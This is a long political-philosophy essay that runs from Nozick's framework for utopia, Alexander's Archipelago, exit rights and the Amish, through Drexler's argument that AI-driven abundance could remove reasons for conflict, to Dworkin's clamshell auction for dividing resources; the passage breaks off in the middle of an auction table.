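Nozick still thought that a choice of communities was better than any single society. He listed some forty people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Bobby Fischer, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He also asked whether their society would be rural or urban, and whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. Even people who share all their values may weigh them differently and so want different communities. And even if one kind of society were best for everyone,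 Nozick argued, people and their relationships are too complicated for anybody to work out that society in advance, so the way to find it is to let people try many communities and abandon the ones they dislike.

This search works only if people leave bad communities. People can move freely between imagined worlds, so anyone who stays in one must be satisfied. Bader points out that real people may stay in a community that doesn't suit them because they would have to give up too much to leave or because somebody forces them to stay.

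Nozick's framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it can be as restrictive as their members will accept. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a short guide to his argument, mentions communes, towns with private property, and communities that put a particular form of worship at the centre of public life. A community may ban books or regulate sex, and a kibbutz may require members who want to keep a private income to leave.

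Nozick thought that nearly every utopian could accept this framework, except those he called imperialistic, who would force everybody into one pattern of life. Contrary to a common misreading, Bader points out, the framework allows imperialists to form communities and live exactly as they think everyone should, as long as they don't impose that life on others. In principle it can give everybody the kind of community they want to live in, but it can't also give everybody the kind of neighbours they want, because those wishes contradict each other. People with values about others' conduct will therefore not find it neutral. Someone who believes that the next community tortures animals, for example, will see the common authority as using force to protect the torturers.

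Nozick's respect for free choice also led him to believe that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. By that reasoning, a community could ask newcomers to sign away the right to leave, and the common authority would have to send runaways back. An authority that refused to enforce such contracts would be overruling some people's choices in order to preserve the right to leave. It would still have to refuse, because otherwise communities could abolish that right by making newcomers give it up as a condition of entry.

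### The Archipelago's rules

Nozick left most of the details open. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander filled in many of them in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts from a weakness in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Cigarette advertisements, for example, cause harm indirectly by leading more people to smoke. If the law may prevent indirect harms like this one, every faction can describe whatever it dislikes as a harm and try to ban it.

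Alexander presents his solution as a story in which a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Conservative Christians found one community, strict libertarians another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with a few tasks.

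UniGov bans war, and every community contributes to a single army that stops any of them from invading another. This would remove the security dilemma that Posen described, since communities would not need to arm against their neighbours, but it would also leave them with no way to resist the shared army.

UniGov also controls spillovers between islands, such as carbon emissions that warm everyone's climate, so someone has to decide what counts as a spillover. One island might teach its children that the people on the next are vermin, but not have attacked them yet. A devout island might believe that its neighbours' blasphemy will bring God's anger on the whole chain. Alexander invented the islands to escape arguments about indirect harm, but cases like these bring the arguments back, and an army would enforce whichever answer won. There should still be fewer such arguments than in a mixed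 society, because the effects of a cigarette advertisement, for example, mostly stay on the island that allows it.

Communities may also refuse unwanted information. If one of them wants no television, nobody may send it televisions or broadcast to it. Each community decides how much contact it has with the rest, which in practice means that whoever governs it decides. If an islander wants to read a foreign newspaper and the rulers want to keep it out, UniGov sides with the rulers. To enforce the rule, UniGov would also have to monitor what passes between the islands.

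Alexander considers protecting children UniGov's most important task. He imagines a conservative Christian couple whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island, and if anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the city. (A workable rule would punish the people responsible, since destroying a city also harms others there who want to leave.) A younger child might not know that leaving is possible, or might think it wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to tell children about the other islands, give them a basic view of the world and explain how to leave.

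This class is the only message that no community may block, and it can't be neutral. A community that rejects evolution, or believes that souls who leave the faith are lost, will not accept UniGov's view of the world as merely basic. Bader's analysis of Nozick implies the same, because any rule about what communities may be like, beyond the ban on force, favours the utopias compatible with that rule.

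Finally, UniGov taxes opportunistic moves. Parents might raise their children on an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave for a low-tax island once the children have grown up. Alexander suggests that they should keep paying extra tax. He sees that the lesbian daughter shouldn't have to subsidise the island she fled, so he considers sending the money to UniGov instead. UniGov would then have to judge why each person moved, and it would profit from deciding that the motive was bad. Governments have used such charges to stop people leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants with degrees large sums, on the grounds that the state had paid for their education. The burden fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel.

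### Who controls the common authority

Alexander says almost nothing about who runs UniGov. In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, an anonymous critic asks who would serve in its army, choose its leaders and write the curriculum. Alexander's islanders are proud of UniGov and mostly happy to fund it, but the critic calls this taxation without representation. A reader replied that a model can clarify a problem without being complete, and Alexander offered the islands as a pure case to compare real societies with, not as a plan. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it wouldn't help anyone set up such a government. Nozick knew that an authority strong enough to do its job would be hard to control, and he left the problem to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

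Elections don't easily solve this problem. If every person has a vote, the communities that grow fastest can eventually take over the authority. Unequal growth also complicates the division of resources. If every community has one vote, a group can gain votes by splitting into fifty villages, since anybody may found a community. A constitution can stop any majority from changing some rules, but somebody has to appoint the judges who interpret it. Real federations combine these arrangements, and they have lasted best where the members also had some independent power.

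That independent power is difficult to arrange here. The communities face the commitment problem that Fearon described, because handing over their weapons weakens them and leaves nothing outside the authority to hold it to its promises. If they keep militias, they can resist a tyrannical authority but can also attack each other. The controller of a simulated world would have even more complete power over those inside.

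The capital could also bias the authority over time. UniGov governs it directly and admits anyone who asks, and teachers always name it first when they tell children where they could go. Alexander intends the capital to be inoffensive, but after a few generations many of its residents would be people who had rejected a stricter community, or their descendants. UniGov would probably recruit its officers and teachers there. The strict communities would then have good reason to see UniGov as a rival society with an army, even if nobody in it meant them harm.

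### Kukathas's thinner version

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would not grant many of these powers. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities above them. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that the sea in Kukathas's metaphor is the liberal society, and the islands are associations that make their own rules and enforce them on their members. People who won't comply leave, or the association excludes them. This freedom has value even for people who care nothing for freedom, because it lets them live by their consciences whether or not they chose their beliefs.

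Kukathas's communities must let members leave, but they don't have to be democratic, treat men and women equally or prepare children for life elsewhere. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh contrasts this with the position of Will Kymlicka, another liberal theorist, who asks minority communities to respect basic liberties and encourage personal autonomy among their members. Kukathas's approach gives a central government less power to abuse, but it gives very little help to anyone who can't leave.

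Groups can block exit without breaking any of these rules. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines an association of white people who shun a black family and any white person who won't join in. Each member only chooses their own company, as any individual may, but together they create something like apartheid. Nozick thought such a boycott couldn't last because somebody would always gain by breaking it. The threat to shun deserters can prevent this, provided people fear being shunned more than they want the extra business. Racial segregation in the American South lasted for generations, but laws and violence helped maintain it, so it doesn't show whether shunning alone would be enough.

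### What it takes to leave

Nozick saw that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply than "don't join", because someone who has spent half a lifetime in a community has friends there and has helped to build it. He suggested that members could protect themselves with a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it changed its character and they objected. They could use the money to move. Newcomers with something to offer could demand such terms, but people who grew up in the community never had a chance to negotiate.

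Alexander himself has doubts about exit. Americans can move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools, crime rates and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because family, work and property keep them where they are. This suggests that the threat of departure does little to discipline a mediocre government, though it may do more against severe oppression. Alexander mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America and the black Southerners who moved north, both in the millions.

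The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected that the people who most need a right to leave benefit least from it. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she argued that girls in patriarchal groups often get less education than boys, marry earlier and learn from childhood that their place is to obey. This makes them less able than the men to leave, or to win better treatment by threatening to leave. Many also want to keep their religion and relatives and be treated fairly within the group, and a right to leave doesn't give them that.

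Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), tried to define which losses a group may fairly impose on former members. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and no law could change that. Former friends have the right to stop calling. But a group shouldn't be able to ruin people financially for leaving. One of his examples was the Hutterites, a Christian group that holds all property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had converted to another church, and the expelled members asked for a share of what their work had helped to build. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1970 that they were entitled to nothing. Barry thought the law should limit financial costs like these.

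Kukathas replied that a choice can be free even if it means giving up a great deal. Someone with a very high salary would lose a lot by resigning, but is still free to resign. He is right that having much to lose by leaving is different from being forced to stay. But communities under a common authority need the right to leave in order to restrain their leaders and show that their members consent, and it does neither if members would lose so much that hardly any of them could leave.

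Kukathas has a stronger reply, which is that a state with the power to enter any community to rescue its members may do more damage than the community's own leaders. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and officials often believed they were helping. An abusive common authority could also harm everyone, not just the members of one community, and leave them nowhere to go. These dangers are a good reason to limit what the authority may do, but they don't do much to answer Okin, who is concerned about the people those limits leave without help. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas treats the right to leave as varying with the character of the group, the society outside and the leaver's own role and status. A believer who comes to disagree with the group may have to choose between conscience and home. In *Living According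 to Conscience* (2021), Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but conclude that freedom of exit does not protect it well enough.

Children are the most difficult case, because they haven't chosen their community. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, opposes compulsory schooling under a central standard because it could let the state prescribe the correct view of disputed questions. It proposes that people whose parents failed to educate them should be able to sue as adults. It expects few such cases, since any community has to trade with outsiders and so must teach its children skills that others will pay for. But a community can trade even if it teaches those skills only to some of its boys. Lawsuits also help only people who know that courts exist and that their education was poor, and by then the harm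 is done. Alexander's visiting teacher reaches children in time, but it also gives UniGov a place in every school.

People who leave a group also need somewhere to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country but no right to enter another. In 1939 the German liner St. Louis carried more than 900 people, almost all of them Jewish refugees, across the Atlantic. Germany had let them go, but Cuba admitted fewer than 30, the United States and Canada took none, and the ship returned to Europe, where about 250 of the passengers later died in the Holocaust. Kukathas accepts that freedom to leave a group means little without a wider society that is open to leavers, and in Alexander's Archipelago they can go to the capital. If groups divided up all the territory anyone could reach, no unclaimed place would remain for leavers, so the groups would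 have to set one aside at the start, with resources that could grow with the number who arrived.

### The Old Order Amish

The Fraser Institute's guide gives the Amish as an example of a community that fits Nozick's framework. Nobody has grounds to stop them from living without electricity, even if outsiders think it improves life, as long as they hold no one captive. The Amish come from the Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise adults instead of infants. Both Catholic and Protestant governments once persecuted the Anabaptists. The Amish split from other Anabaptists in 1693, in Switzerland and Alsace, and many emigrated to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. The congregations that stayed in Europe died out or merged with other churches, the last of them in 1937.

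The Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, accept some technology. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 families, sets its own rules by considering how a device would affect the community. Most refuse to own cars but will hire a driver. They stay off the public electricity grid, though many run workshop tools on compressed air. A district may forbid a telephone in the kitchen, where it would interrupt family life, but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane. They also choose not to own televisions, so no government has to jam broadcasts for them, and disapproving neighbours do most of the enforcement. A group whose members largely agree may therefore need much less help from a common authority than Alexander's rule on information would provide. Smartphones now challenge this self-enforcement because they are easy to hide.

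The Amish conflict with the state over schooling reached the US Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related Amish Mennonite church, refused to send their 14- and 15-year-old children to high school, and a local court fined them $5 each. The Amish traditionally avoid lawsuits, so a committee of outsiders led by a Lutheran minister organised the defence.

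The Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger accepted expert evidence that compulsory high school could destroy the community. He reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little to eight years of lessons followed by practical training on the farm. He also saw no evidence in the case that people who left the Amish became a burden on anyone.

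Justice Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. The third, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, so Douglas agreed with the Court about her father. He would have sent the other cases back so that the children could be heard. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and leaving school at 14 could permanently prevent that. Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, so the children's wishes were not at issue. His answer may have settled the legal question, but it doesn't address Douglas's concern. Still, a hearing would have been a weak safeguard, because a 14-year-old who has known only one way of life, and who must answer in front of her parents, can hardly show that she would choose it over others.

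The Amish have flourished since, growing in North America from about 178,000 people in 2000 to more than 400,000 by the mid-2020s, according to estimates by the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. Couples often have six or more children, and around 85 per cent or more of the children eventually join the church. Bader's point about how hard it is to move applies to that figure, which would be just as high if many people stayed only because they couldn't face leaving.

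Some features of Amish life make the choice more real than that. Amish people are baptised as adults, usually between about 18 and 22, after some years in which their parents supervise them less closely. Those who leave before baptism don't normally face formal shunning, but if they leave afterwards, their own family may refuse to eat at the same table with them. Anyone who leaves can rent a room in the next town without needing permission to enter the society outside, because the Amish are already American or Canadian citizens.

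Evidence on schooling, however, suggests that retention measures more than contentment. A study in northern Indiana by the sociologist Thomas Meyers found that Amish people who had attended public schools left more often than those who had gone to Amish schools. They may have known more about the alternatives or been able to get better jobs, or their parents may have been less strict to begin with.

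The Amish also rely heavily on the state around them. They are pacifists with no police or army. In 2011 followers of Samuel Mullet, who led a breakaway Amish community at Bergholz, Ohio, broke into the homes of other Amish people and cut off the men's beards and the women's hair. Part of the quarrel was over the right to leave. Mullet had excommunicated families who moved away, and other Amish bishops had overruled him so that the families could join other churches. The bishops had no power to stop the attacks, so that fell to sheriffs and the FBI. A federal jury convicted Mullet and 15 followers in 2012. An appeals court later overturned the hate-crime convictions but left others in place.

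The state's tolerance of the Amish has varied. During the First World War the army drafted Amish men, and soldiers in the camps abused some of those who refused to drill or wear a uniform. In later drafts they could do civilian work instead. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension system, if they gave up its benefits. That suits people whose church will care for them in old age, but those who leave at 50 may have neither the church nor a pension. In 2019 New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination, and it later fined Amish schools that did not comply. Measles can spread outside a community, so this was a dispute about spillovers, which the state decided.

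### How far the Amish case extends

The Amish have kept a distinct way of life for more than three centuries without governing any territory of their own. Their neighbours have had little reason to object, because the Amish make up roughly 0.1 per cent of the US population, don't seek to govern anyone else, and can be exempted from laws with little burden on other people. Burger said in *Yoder* that probably few other religious groups could make as strong a case for an exemption.

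The Mormons got no such exemption for polygamy. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879) the Supreme Court ruled that religious freedom didn't protect the practice, and federal pressure later ended it. The Mormons had their own region in Utah and dominated its politics, but the federal government was stronger and most Americans hated polygamy. The same constitution protected one minority's customs but not another's, and the biggest difference between the cases was how much the majority objected. A common authority that answers to a majority is likely to give less protection to communities whose customs the majority dislikes, even if its founding rules require neutrality.

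Sovereignty might be worse for a small, peaceful group than living under a common authority. An independent Amish country would have no army and would still need a protector, but its people would lose the courts and the vote they have now. A group that could defend itself would give up much more by joining and gain less from the protection. The common authority would therefore have the most to offer communities that could never threaten it, and would have to win over the powerful ones by other means.

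## Whether abundance removes the reason to fight: Drexler's thousandfold expansion

A powerful group can mostly protect itself, so a common authority offers it little extra protection. It might still leave others alone if it valued a secure share of the future more than a gamble on getting all of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks very advanced technology could bring this about. He made the case in a talk at EA Global 2018, a London conference for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, and in a blog essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024).

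When two actors divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. Ordinary growth does little to change this. At 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the world economy's usual rate, a 50 per cent increase takes about twelve years, and one side could still ruin the other. Suppose A and B start with 0.5 units each and the total grows to 1.5. If A takes 90 per cent, B has 0.15 and is much poorer than before. If the total grows to 1,000, A can take 90 per cent and B still has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

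Drexler also argues that A would have little reason to try for the 90 per cent, because the attempt would provoke opposition and A could lose the expansion itself. In his view, A does better by aiming for a division that the other parties find reasonably fair. He calls the range of outcomes in which everybody gains greatly "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a "Pareto improvement" if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

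### The arithmetic

The argument depends on diminishing returns. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. He makes his case with graphs and doesn't calculate how large a risk would deter a fight, though the calculation is easy.

Let the total grow from 1 to T. If A keeps the peace, it gets half of T. If it fights, it gets 90 per cent of T when it wins, but with probability q it fails, misses the expansion and is left with the 0.5 it had at the start. Fighting pays if

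(1 − q) ln(0.9T) + q ln(0.5) > ln(0.5T),

which simplifies to q < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8T). The table gives the highest risk of failure at which A would still fight. The middle column uses a slightly stronger aversion to risk than the logarithm implies. It comes from US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and which put people's "relative risk aversion" at 1.4, where the logarithm has 1 and linear values have 0.

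| Total after growth | Logarithmic values | Risk aversion of 1.4 | Linear values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 54% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 12% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | under 0.1% | 44% |

With a total of 1.5, an actor with logarithmic values would fight even if it thought it would probably lose, but with a total of 1,000 it would need to be about 92 per cent sure of winning. Few attackers can be that sure, so on these assumptions Drexler is right that the expansion would deter most fights.

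A larger expansion gives A less reason to fight because A would forgo all of it if the fight failed. The gain from getting 90 per cent instead of half stays the same, at ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000, so it becomes small compared with the loss from a failed fight.

For an actor with linear values, the prize grows as fast as the loss. The threshold falls towards four-ninths, about 44 per cent, and stays there however large the total becomes. Such an actor would fight for 90 per cent of a galaxy, or of a billion galaxies, if it had a 60 per cent chance of winning. If people's values are mixed, as MacAskill suggests, abundance would satisfy the saturating part, but they would still have the linear part to fight over.

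### What a loser keeps

The result also depends on what happens to the loser. In the calculation above, A loses the expansion if it fights and fails. If instead the expansion goes ahead whoever wins, and the loser gets the remaining 10 per cent, the size of the total no longer affects the decision. With logarithmic values, A would fight at any risk of failure below 27 per cent, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance deters a war that might wreck the industries or kill the people who would produce it. It does much less to deter a quick seizure of power that leaves the factories running.

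Drexler answers this in a note, though he makes the point for a slightly different reason. He points out that someone living on $100,000 a year would be far keener to reach $200,000 than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. People judge a prospect from their current position, and from there two enormous fortunes look much alike. If that is right, even a loser's tenth of a vast total could look nearly as good as a winner's share, and fighting for more would seem pointless.

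This seems true of most people, but only while they are still at the starting point. A group that already has 500 units may see 900 as a chance to nearly double its wealth. Drexler therefore says his argument requires decision-makers to face, in effect, one decision about the whole expansion. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the blog's arguments, repeats the condition. If growth arrives in steps of 50 per cent, with an even split after each, a thousandfold expansion takes about 17 steps. At each step, an actor with logarithmic values faces the 59 per cent threshold again.

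Dividing resources in repeated steps can also help keep the peace, because a party that cheats at one step can expect the other to retaliate at the next. But this fails if one successful grab leaves the victim too weak to retaliate. The parties would do better to settle the division once, before the growth begins, in a form that neither could reopen.

### Compromise against a winner-takes-all contest

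In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik reached a similar conclusion without assuming any growth. He imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build a very powerful AI, with the winner deciding what happens to wild ecosystems. The deep ecologists want to preserve these ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

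A compromise could be worth more. The welfarists might remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keeping some of every species. Each side might then get about 60 for certain. This is possible because meeting each side's most important wishes takes relatively little from the other, so both have diminishing returns to control over the outcome.

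Many groups want even less than that. Tomasik mentions egoists who would be content with one immortal copy of themselves, and people who mainly want humanity to survive. Either wish would take a tiny fraction of the resources in space. For these groups, a compromise works like insurance, because it replaces a small chance of getting far more than they need with near certainty of getting enough. Such a deal is possible even if only one side dislikes risk. Losing one house barely affects an insurance company, but the company can still profit by insuring a homeowner who would be badly affected.

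The gain from splitting resources can disappear when neither side dislikes risk. Suppose two factions have linear values, one wanting only paperclips and the other only staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources, and the second is likewise indifferent between its chance and a guaranteed third. Unless they want different resources and can trade, splitting only saves them what the contest would have used up.

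That saving may still be large. If the contest would destroy a tenth of everything, the two factions could share that tenth by avoiding it. But the saving is a tenth however much there is to divide, so abundance doesn't strengthen the case for peace between them. As in Fearon's $100 example, a deal exists, but the parties may not trust each other to keep it.

A few actors would prefer the contest even if they lost something by it. For example, someone might think that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then give them only a quarter of the value of having it all, so an even chance of getting everything would be worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. That seems right for people, but it's a less safe assumption for AI systems, because designers can give them almost any goal.

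Tomasik's bargains also favour the stronger side. In one example, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 per cent. A standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, gives them about 88 and 34 respectively. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the ecologists stay far ahead. Tomasik accepts this as unavoidable, since a strong party has no selfish reason to settle for less than it could expect to win.

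### What can be sufficient, and what can't

A group with saturating values can have enough resources, because taking the rest would add very little. Drexler gives two sound reasons to expect that having enough will become easier. Some desires are satiable, and any number of people can use the same information at once, so a new medicine's design doesn't have to be divided. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, extends this idea, suggesting that diminishing returns might leave advanced civilisations with no incentive to spread through space, which would explain why we see no sign of them. That would require nearly every group to have saturating values, because a single group with linear values would take what the others had left.

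Other goods don't become plentiful at all. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod distinguished "democratic wealth", which everyone could eventually have, from "oligarchic wealth", which only a minority could ever have, such as a home in the best part of New York. Fred Hirsch developed the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and introduced the term "positional goods". He never defined it clearly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, or at least can't grow without a loss of quality.

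The limit may be physical, as with paintings by dead masters or beautiful landscapes. It may also be social, since a status symbol stops working once everybody owns one, and an undiscovered holiday spot loses its appeal once enough people have found it. Such goods go to people who are richer or better qualified than the rest, so making everyone a thousand times richer raises the prices without changing who gets the goods.

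Abundance could even make these goods more important. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that land on Earth will rise in value as machines make other things cheap. It also notes that people value an original more than a perfect copy partly because owning the original confers status. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that more of the economy will revolve around status once abundance has met many of people's needs.

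In the essay, Drexler grants that concern for relative status limits how far the parties' goals can align. He says that a vast expansion would reduce the problem "to some degree", because large differences in wealth could coexist with high living standards for all. In the talk, he pictures billionaires still on top, building starships, while the poorest people are still at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft.

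This argument has some force, since people at the top could accept everyone else getting richer without losing their rank. But it applies only to those who are content with the present order, not to a country that wants to overtake its rival or to two equal powers that each want to be first. If both powers care only about their share of the total, half is worth 0.5 to them and nine-tenths is worth 0.9, however large the total becomes, so growth doesn't affect their choice of whether to fight.

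Status is still a weaker reason for war than this might suggest. Hirsch thought people compete for positional goods mostly by outbidding each other, studying longer to qualify for the same jobs, or crowding in until the good is spoiled. This wastes a lot of effort but rarely kills anyone. Living separately might also help, if people compare themselves mainly with those they meet. Distant groups could then have their own honours and best neighbourhoods, and care little about who ranked highest elsewhere.

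Holy places are harder to share because believers accept no substitute for the particular site. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give way in exchange for something else they hold sacred. A thousandfold increase in wealth would let one side offer more for the other's shrine, but the larger offer might only cause greater offence.

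### Power over others

Some people want to rule their neighbours or see an enemy humiliated, and separation denies them this however generous their own share is. Drexler admits in the essay that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic", and he offers no way for abundance to satisfy these people.

The problem with leaving this out is visible in *Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 essay in which Drexler gives illustrative payoffs for two rival powers. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each, victory 100 and defeat −100. With those figures, a power would need more than a 97.5 per cent chance of victory to prefer a contest to cooperation. But Drexler assigns the figures instead of deriving them, and he concedes in a note that they reflect material welfare and may undervalue the "joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred soil. If victory were worth 300 to a leader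 who wanted those things, a 49 per cent chance of winning would be enough.

Drexler hopes instead to stop such people from acting on their wishes. In the talk he asserted that one can describe situations in which oppression is reduced in a stable way, but he didn't describe one. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer of his work, lists questions he says little about, including how a world with such enormous capabilities might go badly wrong.

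### A richer neighbour

A group that wants only safety may also have to care about relative wealth. If A and B start out equal and end up with 900 units and 100 units, B is 200 times richer than before, but its neighbour now has nine times its resources. B may fear losing everything it has gained. This undermines the idea that any reasonable share will do, since B needs a share large enough to defend.

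Such an imbalance could arise without any fighting. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so most of the solar system's energy lies beyond it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the first country to build industry in space could turn a temporary lead in technology into overwhelming material superiority without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. Nobody could object by Pareto's standard, but everyone else would depend on that country's restraint.

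Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Drexler's suggestion that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but counter with the old observation that uneven growth leads to war. They expect fear of being overtaken to be especially strong with AI, because rivals can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and because a small lead might grow very quickly. Even if a first strike would fail, fear of one could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

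Promises from the richer side may not help much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure rivals as it gained power through AI, points out that penalties that look enormous today may look trivial after massive growth. A country might, for example, deposit a trillion dollars that it would forfeit if it attacked. Once its economy had grown a thousandfold, it could lose the deposit and hardly notice. Its leaders may also have been replaced by then, or changed their minds. Drexler relies on growth to make getting a larger share seem less urgent, but the same growth would also make the penalty for breaking a promise seem smaller.

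In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler says that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security, but he doesn't explain why. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, published later in 2024, he argues that AI and automated manufacturing could let states build so many defensive systems that offensive forces become useless, while new inspection methods could show each side what the other has deployed without exposing its legitimate secrets. *Coercive Cooperation* connects this to the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

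Drexler argues for his answer to the fear of a richer neighbour and describes a mechanism. He doesn't provide a design for these defences or estimate what resources a defender would need to hold off an attacker with nine times as many. He writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but an attacker could say the same about thwarting a defence. If inspectors can't measure AI capabilities reliably, they may also miss the preparations that matter most. In a later summary, Drexler states the limit of the economic argument, which is that abundance changes what the parties want but does nothing by itself to make them safe.

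### Parties who doubt the expansion

None of this deters a party that doesn't believe the expansion will come. Suppose A has logarithmic values and gives a thousandfold expansion only a 10 per cent chance, expecting the total otherwise to stay at 1. It would fight at any risk of failure below 46 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if it were certain of the expansion. If it gave the expansion even odds, the threshold would be about 15 per cent. A party can therefore be deterred without being certain, as long as it thinks the expansion is a serious possibility.

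Doubts about the size of the expansion are reasonable. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that technological progress has raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century. At that rate, a hundred years of progress compressed into ten would multiply incomes by about 2.7, which still leaves the threshold at 37 per cent. Reaching 1,000 takes something more, such as robots that build more robots, or industry in space. Rendall and colleagues add the sceptics' point that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

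Drexler sees this as the main practical obstacle. In the talk he said that the technologies policymakers find credible don't overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic. He proposes that analysts in rival countries work out draft agreements in unofficial talks, starting from milder assumptions such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. Governments would then have plans ready when AI progress became impossible to ignore. This is a sensible programme, but he gives little evidence for his prediction that governments would adopt the plans.

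Timing may also prevent abundance from removing the reason to fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance that whoever first builds superintelligence will share power and resources with the other, because a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth more to most people than a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. But the progress that would convince doubters of the expansion might also reveal which country was going to win, and that country would then have less reason to agree.

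Drexler expects the uncertainty to last, because nobody can know how fast AI will advance, what a rival has developed in secret or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. He may be right about the early stages, but he allows that late in the race one side might become confident of victory, and that its rival might then strike first to avoid subjugation. The parties would have to agree after the expansion became believable but before anyone knew who would win, and that period could be very short.

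## Dividing resources fairly: Dworkin's island auction and Rawls's two societies

Parties who agree to share the future before they know who would win it still have to decide what each of them gets. Equal shares are the obvious answer, but it is hard to say when two shares are equal if the groups want different things. A hectare of desert is the same size as a hectare of harbour, but hardly anyone would trade the harbour for the desert. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to compare such resources in "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" (1981).

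### The clamshell auction

Dworkin imagines that survivors of a shipwreck reach an island nobody owns and want to divide its resources equally. They could give everyone an equal share of everything, but then people who never eat meat would get cattle. They could instead try to make everyone equally satisfied, but *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that people with expensive tastes would then get far more than people with modest ones, however little that left for everyone else.

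In Dworkin's island auction, each survivor gets an equal number of clamshells, which have no other use, to bid for what they want. An auctioneer sets a price for every lot and adjusts the prices, dividing lots where necessary. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the process ends when the market clears and nobody wants to repeat the auction. The division then passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own, though people may still feel envious in the ordinary sense.

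For example, suppose foresters and fishers each have 100 clamshells to bid for three resources. Each group divides 100 points among the resources according to how much it values them, and half of a resource is worth half its points.

| Resource | Size | Points from the foresters | Points from the fishers | Final price in clamshells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 900 hectares | 54 | 10 | 75 |
| Farmland | 100 hectares | 36 | 36 | 50 |
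| Harbour | 10 hectares | 10 | 54 | 75 |

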